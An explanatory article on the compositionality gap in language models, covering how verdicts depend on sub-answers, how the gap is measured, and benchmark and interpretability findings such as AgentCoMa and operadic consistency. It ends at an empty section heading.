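# Why language models can answer the parts of a question correctly and still give a wrong or hedged final verdict

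## How a verdict depends on its parts, and how the last step is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often have to answer questions that depend on smaller questions. Suppose someone asks, "Can my aunt have lunch at the corner café? She uses a wheelchair and can't eat gluten." The model has to find out from the café's web page whether a wheelchair can get through the door and whether the kitchen serves anything without gluten. If it correctly finds that the entrance has no step and the soup is gluten-free, the answer is yes, but the model may still say no or hedge.

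The last step can still fail. The model may contradict its own findings, for example by writing that the entrance is level and the soup is safe, then advising another café. Or it may hedge, replying that everything depends on the aunt's needs, although the question stated them. If the web page instead had no information about gluten, the model could establish only that the entrance is level, and the right reply would be that nobody can tell whether the café is suitable until someone rings the kitchen. Replying "Yes, book a table" would then be overcommitment, because the model hasn't established that the soup is safe.

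A *sub-question* is one part of a larger question, and a *sub-answer* is the model's answer to that part. The *verdict* is the final judgement, choice or action that should follow from the sub-answers. A *combination rule* determines the verdict from the sub-answers. In the example of the aunt's lunch, the rule is that both conditions must hold. An *aggregation error* is a verdict that does not follow from the model's own sub-answers under the applicable combination rule. *Hedging* means withholding a verdict or making it vague when the sub-answers settle it. *Overcommitment* means giving a one-sided verdict when the sub-answers support only a mixed or undecided one.

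An aggregation error is a mismatch between the verdict and the model's own sub-answers, whether or not those sub-answers are true. Suppose the cook thickens the soup with wheat flour, but the model lists it as gluten-free and concludes that the aunt can eat there. The verdict is wrong, but it contains no aggregation error because it follows from the false sub-answer. Reading the menu more carefully would fix it. A model can also make an aggregation error and still reach the right verdict, for example if it wrongly reports three steps at the door, then ignores that report and says yes.

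Another fault is a bad *decomposition*. Decomposition means splitting a question into sub-questions, which either a person or the model can do. Suppose the lunch is on a Monday, when the café is closed, but the sub-questions cover only the door and the soup. Both sub-answers can be right and the verdict can follow from them, but the aunt still can't have lunch there. In an experiment, the same omission can make a correct verdict look inconsistent. If the researchers' list includes only the door and the soup, a model that correctly answers no because the café is closed will seem to contradict itself.

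### Four combination rules

Substitution uses the answer to one question to form the next. For example, to find the year the author of *Dracula* was born, we first identify the author, Bram Stoker, and then find his birth year, 1847. If f maps a book to its author and g maps a person to their birth year, the verdict for a book x is g(f(x)). A wrong author usually leads to a wrong year, but not always, since two writers can share a birth year.

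A conjunction requires every condition to hold, as with the aunt's lunch, so a single "no" decides the verdict even if other conditions are still unknown. If the café has three steps and no ramp, the aunt cannot eat there whatever the soup contains, and a model that says it must check the menu before answering is hedging. If every known condition holds and one is still unknown, the verdict is open.

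A weighted sum adds up points. A teacher might give an essay 5 points for a sound argument, 3 for evidence and 2 for spelling, with a pass mark of 6. In general, criterion i carries a weight wᵢ, and vᵢ is 1 if the work meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The score is

S = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

and the work passes when S reaches the pass mark τ. An essay with a sound argument, clean spelling and no evidence scores 7 and passes. Under conjunction the same essay fails. (Conjunction is in fact the special case in which the pass mark equals the full 10 points.) So identical sub-answers can lead to opposite verdicts, and anyone who accuses a model of an aggregation error has to say which rule they are applying.

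When the task is to choose the highest value, only the order of the options matters. If three savings accounts will pay £41, £56 and £38 over a year after fees, a saver who wants the most money should take the £56 account. A model that miscalculates that account's return as £50 still picks the right one, because £50 is still the highest. If a model calculates all three returns correctly but recommends the £41 account, it has made an aggregation error.

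### Asking the parts, then the whole

In the basic test, researchers write a question, its sub-questions and an answer key. They ask the model each sub-question in its own fresh conversation, so that the other parts can't help or distract it. They ask the whole question in another fresh conversation, without the sub-questions, and call the reply the *direct answer*. Then they mark all the replies against the key and compare the results for the parts with the result for the whole.

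In substitution, the later sub-question makes no sense without the earlier answer, so the researchers fill in the correct one and ask when Bram Stoker was born. A mistake about who wrote *Dracula* then cannot affect the test of whether the model can supply the year.

Marking is easy when the answer is a number or a plain yes. For freer text, researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades, compares or verifies texts, because human graders are expensive in large numbers and simple measures of word overlap capture meaning badly. But both LLM judges and rigid marking programs make mistakes. If either rejects a correct direct answer, the data will wrongly record an aggregation error.

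When a model answers both sub-questions correctly but gets the direct question wrong, the mismatch does not show that the last step was at fault. The model may have got the entrance wrong while working on the whole question, even though it got the entrance right when asked about that alone.

One way to find an aggregation error is to read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Some models write one when prompted to work step by step, others because their developers trained them to. The error is visible if the text contains the correct sub-answers but the verdict contradicts them.

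Another way is to add help in stages. The researchers give the model the whole question with the list of sub-questions, and if it fails, they add the correct sub-answers. A model that succeeds once it has the list probably lacked a plan. If it succeeds only with the sub-answers, it was probably getting one of the parts wrong. If it still fails, the error must be in combining the sub-answers, provided that the list is complete and the answer key is correct. An incomplete list can make a missing step look like a failure to combine.

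### Two formulas for the compositionality gap

The *compositionality gap* is how often a model fails the whole question although it answers each part correctly when asked separately. Researchers turn this idea into a number in two ways, and the two can differ a good deal. Take an invented model and 100 invented questions, each with two parts:

| | Whole right | Whole wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
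| Both parts right | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| At least one part wrong | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

One formula treats the gap as a difference in accuracy:

share with both parts right − share with the whole right = 80% − 51% = 29 percentage points

The other treats it as a conditional failure rate, which looks only at the questions where the model got both parts right:

both parts right but the whole wrong ÷ both parts right = 32/80 = 40%

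The two figures come from the same model and the same answers. They differ partly because one divides by 80 and the other by 100. The rest of the difference comes from the three questions in the lower left of the table, where the model missed a part but still got the whole question right. It may have guessed, taken a shortcut that bypassed the missed part, or done better on that part when it was set within the full question. The difference in accuracy subtracts these three questions from the 32 failures, leaving 29.

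Because of this cancelling, a model can show no difference in accuracy even when it sometimes fails to turn correct sub-answers into a correct verdict. Suppose another model gets both parts right in 60 questions and the whole right in 60, but only 45 questions are in both groups. Its difference in accuracy is zero, but it gets the whole wrong in 15 of the 60 questions where it got both parts right, so its conditional failure rate is 25%.

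The conditional rate has its own weakness, because it scores each model on a different set of questions. If a weak model answers both parts correctly in only ten questions, its rate is based on those ten, which are probably easy, and each failure changes it by ten percentage points. The difference in accuracy at least uses all 100 questions for every model.

The totals alone are not enough to convert one figure into the other. If both parts were right in 80 of 100 questions and the whole was right in 51, the overlap could be anything from 31 to 51 questions, so the conditional failure rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 61%. Finding the actual rate requires the results for each question. Published percentages also depend on the denominator used. The same 32 failures are 32% of all the questions and 65% of the 49 wrong direct answers.

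Researchers sometimes measure the two skills on separate sets of questions, so they have no question-by-question results for the parts. They can then estimate the expected score on the whole by multiplying the scores on the parts. A model that is right 90% of the time on each kind of part should get the whole right about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), if its mistakes on one kind are independent of its mistakes on the other and combining the answers adds no errors. A score well below 81% suggests that combining does add errors. If the mistakes aren't independent because the same questions tend to be hard in both parts, they fall on fewer questions and the expected score is higher than 81%.

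The conditional failure rate can overstate how often a model combines correct sub-answers wrongly. Suppose the model's mistakes are random, so that it has a 90% chance of getting any part right on each attempt. After answering both parts correctly in isolation, it must get both right again to answer the whole question. By the same multiplication, it will do so only 81% of the time, so its conditional failure rate will be about 19% even if it never combines two sub-answers wrongly. This happens because one right answer to a sub-question is weak evidence that the model can produce that answer reliably.

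The term "compositionality gap" comes from Press and colleagues (2022), who tested GPT-3 models on questions that needed two facts in a row. They used it for the conditional rate, but later researchers have also used it for the difference in accuracy, so a "compositionality gap of 30%" is ambiguous without the formula. Plaat, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey*, summarise the finding that made the term popular: larger GPT-3 models improved faster on single facts than on two-step questions, so the gap did not shrink with size. Press and colleagues also proposed a remedy called self-ask, in which the model asks and answers follow-up questions before answering the main one. It scored a few percentage points higher than ordinary chain of thought on three sets of multi-step questions. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and its scores don't show how current models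 perform.

### When the rule is in dispute

All of these measurements depend on knowing how the parts should combine. That is clear when the question is a novelist's birth year, but less clear when a couple asks which of two flats to rent. Suppose the model finds that flat A is cheaper, larger and closer to work, and that flat B is on a quieter street, and then recommends flat B. Someone who counts advantages would call this an aggregation error, but it may be good advice if the couple sleep badly and need quiet more than the other three advantages.

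People who agree on every fact about the flats can still disagree about the weights or the kind of rule to use. One person might let low rent make up for noise, which calls for a weighted sum, while another might reject any flat that isn't quiet. Experts in medicine, law and ethics have had such disagreements, and an answer key based on one side's rule will mark the other side's verdicts wrong. A mismatch between sub-answers and verdict is therefore an error only relative to a rule, and some questions have no generally accepted rule.

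In such cases, researchers can still ask the model to state its weights before it sees the flats, and then check whether its recommendation follows from them. They can also describe the same two flats in different words, for a couple with the same preferences. If the model gives the same sub-answers but now recommends flat A, at least one of its two verdicts is an aggregation error under any fixed rule. Researchers can detect this error without deciding how much a quiet street is worth.

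## Household problems that mix common sense with arithmetic

Some questions have an indisputable combination rule. Suppose a garage holds 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and all the electrical items have to go into a weatherproof cabinet. To count the items that go in, we pick out the electrical ones and add their quantities, which gives 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. The rule is substitution, because the sum uses the list of electrical items from the first step.

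The garage question comes from a benchmark, or standard test set, by Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCoMa*. They wrote 260 such questions and split each one into a common-sense part and an arithmetic part, so that every item has three forms:

| Form | What the model reads | What it has to find | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question | All the tools with their numbers; electrical items go in the cabinet | How many items go in | 5 |
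| Common-sense part | The tools without numbers; electrical items go in the cabinet | Which items go in | Power drill, extension cords, leaf blower |
| Arithmetic part | All the tools with their numbers; the drill, cords and leaf blower go in the cabinet | How many items go in | 5 |

The arithmetic part supplies the correct list, so a model that takes hammers for electrical items can still get it right.

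The questions cover housework, online shopping, science experiments, digital assistants and travel planning. Experts wrote them by hand because GPT-4o tended to give away the common-sense part when asked to write similar ones. For example, one of its attempts stated that wool sweaters shouldn't be ironed. A second expert solved each question before it entered the benchmark. Of the 260 questions, 180 are for testing and 80 are for development.

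Alazraki and colleagues tested 61 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1.5 billion to 141 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used few-shot chain of thought, which means that each prompt began with a few solved examples, here two, that showed the reasoning. The solution to one example picks the Asian cities from a list and then adds up their restaurants, so the prompt already showed the pattern the models needed. A program checked the numerical answers against the key, and GPT-4o judged the common-sense part. For comparison, 45 people with at least a high-school education answered the same questions without calculators or web search.

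### The results

Across all 61 models, the median accuracy was above 85% on each part but only 42% on the whole question. Alazraki and colleagues picked 16 recent models to represent the rest. On average, these got both parts right in about 80% of the items and the whole right in 51%, a difference in accuracy of 29 percentage points. Four of the 16 appear here with the human scores, all in per cent:

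| | Common-sense part | Arithmetic part | Both parts | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9 | 96.1 | 90.0 | 73.3 |
| SimpleRL 32B | 95.6 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 90.6 | 80.6 | 72.2 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 83.9 | 68.3 | 33.3 |
| Non-expert humans | 84.4 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 82.8 |

The humans did worse than the larger models on the parts, yet they beat all 61 models on the whole question. Different people answered the three forms of each item, so the human scores don't show how well one person combines their own sub-answers. The scores do make it unlikely that the whole questions are badly worded or have wrong answers in the key, since either fault would have lowered the human scores too.

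Marking errors could explain only a little of the models' gap. When an expert checked 200 of GPT-4o's marks, about 5% of the answers it had accepted were wrong. Errors at that rate would inflate the share with both parts right by about 4 percentage points.

The row for Llama 3.3 70B gives a range for the conditional failure rate, which is how often the model failed the whole question when it got both parts right. Out of 180 items, it got both parts right in 162 and the whole question right in 132, so it missed at least one part in 18 and failed the whole question in 48. If all 18 were among the 48 failures, it got both parts right in the other 30, and the rate is 30/162, or 18.5%. If none of the 18 were, the rate is 48/162, or 29.6%.

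Even the lower figure is more than chance slips would produce. Given its accuracy on the two parts, this model would get both right on a fresh attempt about 90% of the time (0.939 × 0.961), so chance slips alone would give a conditional failure rate of about 10%. Unstable sub-answers may therefore explain some of this model's failures, but probably not all. *Composition Collapse* (2026) examines this rival explanation for chains of facts.

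On average across the 16 models, 74% of failures on the whole question were on items where the model got both parts right. The share was 58% for models with up to 8 billion parameters and 83% for larger models, which rarely get a part wrong.

Training for reasoning did not narrow the gap, which averaged about 27 points for the six models with ordinary instruction training, 28 for the five that learned reasoning from worked solutions, and 32 for the five that learned it by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. But Alazraki and colleagues capped each reply at 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That is ample for a two-step problem, but some reasoning models write at great length even on easy questions, so the cap may have cut off some of their answers.

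### What a failure looks like

In one of the development items, a fitness app awards a medal for every sports event with at least 20 active athletes. A user has jogged alone every day for a week, played two football matches and four basketball games, and run the London Marathon once. Only the football matches and the marathon count, so the user earns three medals.

When asked only which events qualified, Llama 3.3 70B correctly left out basketball. When given the whole question, it wrote that basketball has two teams of five players but "multiple matches per session", so it counted all four games, added 2 + 4 + 1 and answered seven.

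The addition is correct, and the verdict follows from the sub-answers in that reply. The error is in the sub-answer about basketball, which changed once the model also had a sum to do. This item therefore adds to the compositionality gap, although the reply contains no aggregation error. Alazraki and colleagues describe the wrong answers in general as fluent but inconsistent with the question. They don't report how many went wrong at the choice and how many at the sum, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from cases like this one.

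### Whether the mixture is to blame

Alazraki and colleagues also ran the 16 models on two older benchmarks whose questions need two steps of the same kind. Bamboogle, by Press and colleagues, has 125 questions that need two facts, such as "When did the person who gave the 'I have a dream' speech die?" MultiArith has 180 word problems that need two simple calculations. On Bamboogle, the models got both parts right for 53% of the questions and the full question right for 52%. On MultiArith, they were nearly perfect on both the parts and the full problems, and the average gap between the two was below one point.

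A near-zero difference in accuracy can hide failures, so it helps to check how often models fail a question when they get both parts right. This rate is also lower on Bamboogle, at roughly 17%, than on AgentCoMa, where it is over 40%. These estimates combine the average accuracies with the share of failures in which both parts were right, which was 19% on Bamboogle and 74% on AgentCoMa.

The contrast is large, but the benchmarks differ in more than the mixture of steps. MultiArith dates from 2015, so many models have probably been trained on its problems. Gaps also appear when every step is mathematical. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) chained pairs of school maths problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. They compared each model's score on these pairs, called Compositional GSM, with the product of its scores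 on the separate problems. GPT-4o fell short of that product by only 1.1 points, but GPT-4o mini fell short by 14.2 and the small open model Gemma 2 9B by 37.3.

Larger models also have this gap on harder mathematics. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models 354 maths problems with a list of intermediate steps for each. In 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model could solve every listed step separately but failed the whole problem in all its attempts, even with the list and the correct intermediate answers in the prompt. Removing the cases that an LLM judge flagged as marking errors reduced the range to 24–37%. Some of the lists had also left out a necessary step. The problems were unusually difficult, because Wang and colleagues had selected ones that one small model failed as a whole after solving the steps.

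A gap can therefore appear even when a question doesn't mix two kinds of reasoning. AgentCoMa adds that the gap can be large even with only two easy steps.

### Four explanations

The whole question is longer than the common-sense part, and extra text can distract a model. To test the effect of length, Alazraki and colleagues put the numbers back into the common-sense part, making it nearly as long as the whole question, but still asked only which items to choose. Average accuracy across the 16 models fell from about 88% to 81%. This drop is modest compared with the 29-point gap, and they conclude that length is not the gap's main cause.

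This is the strongest of their four tests because it changes one thing and measures the effect on all 16 models. But averaging obscures a difference between small and large models. Llama 3.1 8B fell by 18 points when the numbers were put back, about half of its 35-point gap, while Llama 3.3 70B fell by only 2. Unneeded numbers may therefore be a large part of the problem for some small models.

Another possible cause is that such mixtures are rare in training data. Alazraki and colleagues measured how predictable each text was to the models with Min-K%++, a score based on the least expected tokens. The whole questions were less predictable than either part, which suggests that their pattern is less familiar. This evidence is indirect, because the score doesn't show what was in the training data, and unfamiliar wording may not cause the mistakes.

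The third test measured attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier text as it writes. The researchers computed a ratio for how much weight falls on the question rather than on the answer so far. It was 71.5 for the common-sense part, 72.2 for the arithmetic part and 70.8 for the whole question. The differences are statistically significant but small, and they come from only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers did not test whether raising the model's attention to the question would improve its answers.

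The last test identified the neurons, or individual computing units, that contribute most to a model's internal representation of the correct answer. If a model used both kinds of reasoning on the whole question, we might expect it to use the neurons for both parts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons for the whole question overlapped 39% with those for the arithmetic part and only 3% with those for the common-sense part. In GeneralReasoner 4B, the figures were 54% and 10%. Alazraki and colleagues infer that the models fall back on arithmetic and leave their common-sense neurons largely inactive.

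The overlap is weaker evidence for this inference than it appears. The method traces neurons for the correct answer rather than the answer the model gave, and the whole question and its arithmetic part have the same correct answer. In the garage example, both answers are 5, while the common-sense answer is a list of tools. The two numerical questions also share most of their wording. A model that solved every item might therefore show the same pattern of overlap. A better test would compare the items a model solved with those it failed, and would cover more than two small models.

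### A remedy, and newer models

Alazraki and colleagues tried self-ask, which makes models deal with follow-up questions first. This might help if models fail because they tackle both steps at once, but the average gap shrank only from 29 points to 27. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 33% to 44% on the whole question, while Art 3B, another small model, dropped from 34% to 20%.

All these results are from models released by about the middle of 2025. Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2026) add preliminary scores for eight commercial models, the newest from early 2025, in the version published in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They don't report how often these models got both parts right, but the scores on the separate parts give a minimum. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 92% and 94% on the parts, so it must have got both right in at least 86% of the items. It got the whole problem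 right in 71%, a gap of at least 15 points.

GPT-4o scored 72% and 76% on the two parts and 68% on the whole question. It could have got both parts right on 48% to 72% of the items, so it may have had no gap between the parts and the whole. The OpenAI models also answered only 60 items from an early version of the benchmark. The public leaderboard that Alazraki and colleagues set up doesn't resolve this either, because its 16 entries, all dated 10 August 2025, are the models from their own study.

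The closest evidence on newer models comes from a different test, in *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks have two to ten steps, and neighbouring steps need different skills, for example a mathematical derivation and then a schedule based on its result. GPT-5.5's accuracy dropped from 72.8% on questions that use one skill throughout to 68.2% on these steps, Claude Opus 4.7's from 75.0% to 70.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 81.7% to 76.3%. The most common failure was to carry on with the skill and answer format of the previous step, such as giving a short number where the task called for a long passage.

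Mixing skills thus still lowers these models' scores, though by far less than the 29 points on AgentCoMa. The two figures aren't directly comparable. He and colleagues averaged the scores of all the steps instead of marking a final answer, and in a chain of up to ten steps an early mistake can spoil later ones. Whether the latest models still have a gap on AgentCoMa's own questions is unknown.

He and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on mixed tasks, which bears on the idea that such tasks are too rare in training data. Its score on their test rose from 34.4% to 58.8% when the training rewarded only correct answers, and to 68.4% when it also rewarded naming a suitable sequence of skills. Practice with mixed tasks evidently helps, but the trained model did better on them than the original had done on single-skill questions, so it must have improved at the skills themselves as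 well as at switching between them.

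## Chains of facts, and whether the model really knew the parts

A model can answer a chain of facts by two routes. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, give the example "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?" On the direct route, the model replies with a name straight away. On the decomposed route, it answers three smaller questions in turn:

1. When did World War 2 end? On 2 September 1945.
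2. Who was President on 2 September 1945? Harry Truman.
3. Who was Harry Truman's wife? Bess Truman.

A model that answers directly could easily give the wrong answer of Eleanor Roosevelt, whose husband was President for most of the war but died in April 1945. Splitting the question up can also lead to an error, because if the model answers the first question with just "1945", the second question has two right answers. Both Roosevelt and Truman were President that year.

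Small models often stop halfway along the chain. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step chains. Each model got at least 19 of the first steps and all 20 second steps right, but only 11 or 12 of the whole questions. A typical mistake was answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), models appear to fail to combine facts that they know. But each model answered each single question only once, and one right answer may not mean that the model knows the fact.

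### One right answer is weak evidence

A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each fact right will fail 19% of questions that need two facts, even if it always combines them correctly. With k facts, the failure rate is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which rises to 34% for four facts and 57% for eight.

*Composition Collapse* raises this objection to the usual measure of the compositionality gap, and its figures are close to those in the example. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, answered 89.9% of single-fact questions correctly. Squaring that gives about 81% for two facts together.

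The 19% figure assumes that the model is equally likely to get every fact right. More likely, it knows some facts firmly and guesses at others. Suppose it always gets 80 out of 100 facts right and has a 50% chance on each of the other 20. It still averages 90%, but a right answer is now stronger evidence that it knows the fact, because 80 of the 90 right answers come from firm knowledge. If someone asks about those 90 facts again, the model will get about 85 right, or 94%. It will get two such facts right 89% of the time, so shaky knowledge would cause about 11% of these two-step questions to fail, rather than 19%.

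Asking each question in several wordings helps further. If researchers accept only the facts that the model gets right in all four wordings, a guessed fact passes one time in sixteen, and failures from shaky knowledge drop to about 1.5%. This works only because the model knows some facts more reliably than others. If it had the same 90% chance of getting every fact right, the accepted facts would be no more reliable than the rest, and the failure rate would stay at 19%.

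### The gap that remains

*Composition Collapse* applies this kind of check to 79 historical facts, such as the invention of the telephone in 1876. A model's answer to a whole question counted only if the model got each fact right in every wording and answered each sub-question correctly when asked separately. The whole questions involve comparing dates. In the simplest, the model decides which of two events came first, and in longer ones it sorts several events or picks out those within a period. The prompt allowed one to four sentences of reasoning.

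Depending on the model, the check removed 15–44% of the cases that would have qualified if one right answer to each part were enough. It lowered the overall failure rates by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unreliable knowledge of the parts explains some of the gap, but most of it remains.

Three models with nearly equal knowledge of single facts differed widely on the simplest questions. The last column comes from a larger test, which used 113 facts that Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B all knew firmly:

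| | Single facts right | Two-fact questions failed | Failed in the larger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7% | 0 of 17 | 0 of 360 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.9% | 3 of 25 | 39 of 360 |
| DeepHermes-3-8B | 88.0% | 9 of 19 | 59 of 360 |

The 47-point difference between Qwen3 and DeepHermes is based on very few questions. In the larger test it shrinks to 16 points, and even there DeepHermes may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers did not use it to select the facts.

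Marking errors make these failure rates too high. When the researchers reviewed 251 failures from the larger test and a smaller pilot, they attributed 70 to marking or formatting. Some of the failures they counted as genuine are also doubtful. Qwen3 was asked what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing, and it correctly named Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, but the answer key had the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another question asks for an event between the end of World War I and the invention of the light bulb, even though the light bulb was invented decades before the war. The answer key for that question is the French Revolution.

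Other failures look real. One model passed the checks on the discovery of penicillin and the end of World War I. When asked which came first, it hedged and answered that it had insufficient evidence, even though the two dates settle the question.

The gap grows quickly with the number of facts. On four-fact questions, Qwen3-8B failed 57% of the cases that passed both checks, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 70%. The type of question also mattered. Qwen3-8B failed 13 of 14 questions that asked it to sort four events, but 5 of 13 that asked which events came after a given one.

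Much of this seems to happen because the model has too few tokens to reason with. With its thinking mode on, which lets it reason at length before answering, Qwen3 solved 13 of the 18 four-fact questions that it had previously failed and that still passed the checks. Its failure rate on four-fact questions fell to 29%. Thinking mode allowed about 16,000 tokens of reasoning, while the standard test allowed 512 tokens for the whole reply.

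Training also helped, but it is uncertain how much. Rewarding Qwen2.5 for correct final answers to two- and four-fact questions cut its four-fact failures from 70% to 24%, while its knowledge of single facts hardly changed. However, training used 120 questions, the same number of two- and four-fact questions as in the benchmark, so the model may have been trained on the test questions. The six- and eight-fact questions give a cleaner comparison because they were not part of this training. Failures fell from 79% to 60% with six facts and from 81% to 74% with eight.

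Another way to rule out forgotten facts as the cause is to put the facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) did this with short texts that give three people's birth years and then state that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model had to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group, without writing any reasoning. Models with 8 billion parameters were at least 99% accurate when the text stated the year directly, but the best reached only about 50% when they had to follow the link, where guessing would give 33%.

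### What happens between the first fact and the last

When a model answers without writing out its steps, its intermediate answer never appears in the text, so researchers have to look for it inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for each token. A final step turns the last layer's numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A method called the logit lens applies that step to the numbers from a middle layer to show which tokens would rank highest if the model stopped there.

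In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) used this method mainly on Llama 3 3B, a small open-weight model. Each of their 18 tasks had two steps, and each prompt gave ten solved examples followed by a new item. In one task, the model had to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, so "bogus" should lead to "authentic" and then to "auténtico". At each layer, they scored each of these words as 1 divided by its rank, so a word ranked tenth scored 0.1.

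In the Spanish task, the intermediate answer rose clearly in the middle layers, before the final answer. In a task that went from a film to its director's birth year, no such rise appeared, and the model seemed to go straight from the film to the year. For *Cape Fear*, for example, the intermediate answer would be Martin Scorsese and the final answer 1942.

In tasks with enough solved examples to analyse, 82% of those examples showed either a clear trace of the middle answer (a best score of at least 0.5) or little to none (below 0.1). A missing trace doesn't prove that the model skipped the middle answer, because the logit lens can detect only information in a form close to the model's final output.

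A visible trace of the middle answer doesn't prove that the model used it either, so Khandelwal and Pavlick ran another test. They took the internal numbers from a run in which the model was translating the opposite of a different word into German, and inserted them into a run of the Spanish task. This made the original Spanish answer much less likely and the Spanish word for the other word's opposite more likely, so the model was using the middle answer, at least in this task.

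They also found that models tend to answer directly, with less trace of a middle answer, when a simple shortcut fits the task. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and in some tasks, adding the same fixed list to every input gives something close to the right answer. How well this shortcut fitted a task accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks in the strength of the trace. The presence of a middle answer was only weakly related to accuracy, so models can perform well when they answer directly.

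A model that takes the direct route doesn't use the middle fact, so it can know every part and still get the whole question wrong. It can also get the whole question right without knowing one of the parts. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro when the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* was born. The model gave the right date when it answered directly, but when it worked through the steps, it named the wrong artist and gave that person's birth date.

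A model that does take both steps can still compute the middle answer too late. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted the correct middle answer at different layers of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Inserting it in the early-to-middle layers raised accuracy on the second step from 3–6% to 20–26%, not far below the 22–34% the models achieved when the question named the middle answer. Inserting it in late layers didn't help, because too little of the second step's computation remained. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that longer chains don't always follow a strict layer-by-layer order.

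How a model learned the facts also matters. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Without written reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

Newer models are better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). Gemini 3 Pro immediately gave the right answer to 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain much of this, since few texts connect Tesla's age at death with radon.

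Written reasoning narrows the gap further but doesn't always close it. On four of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks, when GPT-4o got every step of an item right, it still got the whole item wrong 49% of the time. For o4-mini, a reasoning model from the same company, the figure was 18%. The prompts showed examples but didn't state the task, so some failures may have come from misreading the task. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added instructions for the open-weight models, the gap shrank faster as models got larger.

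### Comparing the two answers

If the direct and decomposed routes give different answers, at least one is wrong, provided that the decomposition is sound and the question has one right answer. This check doesn't require an answer key. Bottman and colleagues call agreement between the two routes *operadic consistency*, after operads, a branch of mathematics about plugging the output of one operation into another.

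The test calls the model three times, first with the whole question, then with the first sub-question, and then with the second sub-question, with the model's own answer to the first filled in. A program then compares the first and third replies. The test covered 12 instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. It used 403 to 625 questions from each of four datasets, all of which came already split into two steps.

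Models whose two answers agreed more often were also more accurate. The table gives the correlation across the 12 models, where 1 would mean that accuracy rises exactly in line with agreement. For comparison, it includes self-consistency, which measures how well ten separately sampled chains of thought agree on an answer:

| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and decomposed answers agree | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
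| Ten chains of thought agree | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.87 |

A high correlation lets us estimate a new model's accuracy without marking its answers. Bottman and colleagues fitted a line to 11 models and used it to predict the twelfth. The predictions were off by 3 points on average and by 13 at worst.

Users more often need to know whether to trust a particular answer. AUROC is one measure of how well a confidence score helps them decide. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. Adding operadic consistency to self-consistency with three samples raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the dataset.

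Bottman and colleagues treat this comparison as equal because each method takes three calls. But the combined score needs both sets of calls, six in total, while the baseline needs only three. The gains were smaller over self-consistency with ten samples, which is a fairer test. Another problem is that they graded the short direct answer, while self-consistency compared answers reached through written reasoning. When they repeated the direct question ten times, agreement among the replies predicted correctness about as well as operadic consistency on StrategyQA, and better on DROP.

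In one example, a reasoning model was asked whom the female star of *Gone with the Wind* married, and it answered directly with Clark Gable, her co-star. When it reasoned step by step, it identified Vivien Leigh and then named her two husbands, so the check correctly flagged the direct answer.

In another case, the model correctly answered "Greek mythology" when asked which mythology the birthplace of the sculptor Eutychides belongs to. The second sub-question in the decomposition left out the word "mythology". The model was asked only what the city, Sicyon, is "part of", and it named the region of Corinthia, so the check raised a false alarm.

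The study is also limited to two-step chains, and human annotators supplied the decompositions for the 12 main models. For five reasoning models, another model extracted two steps from their chains of thought, and the gains in AUROC over three samples were smaller on average, at 0.05 to 0.13. The main test left out the largest commercial models of the time, such as GPT-5.

### When to say "I don't know"

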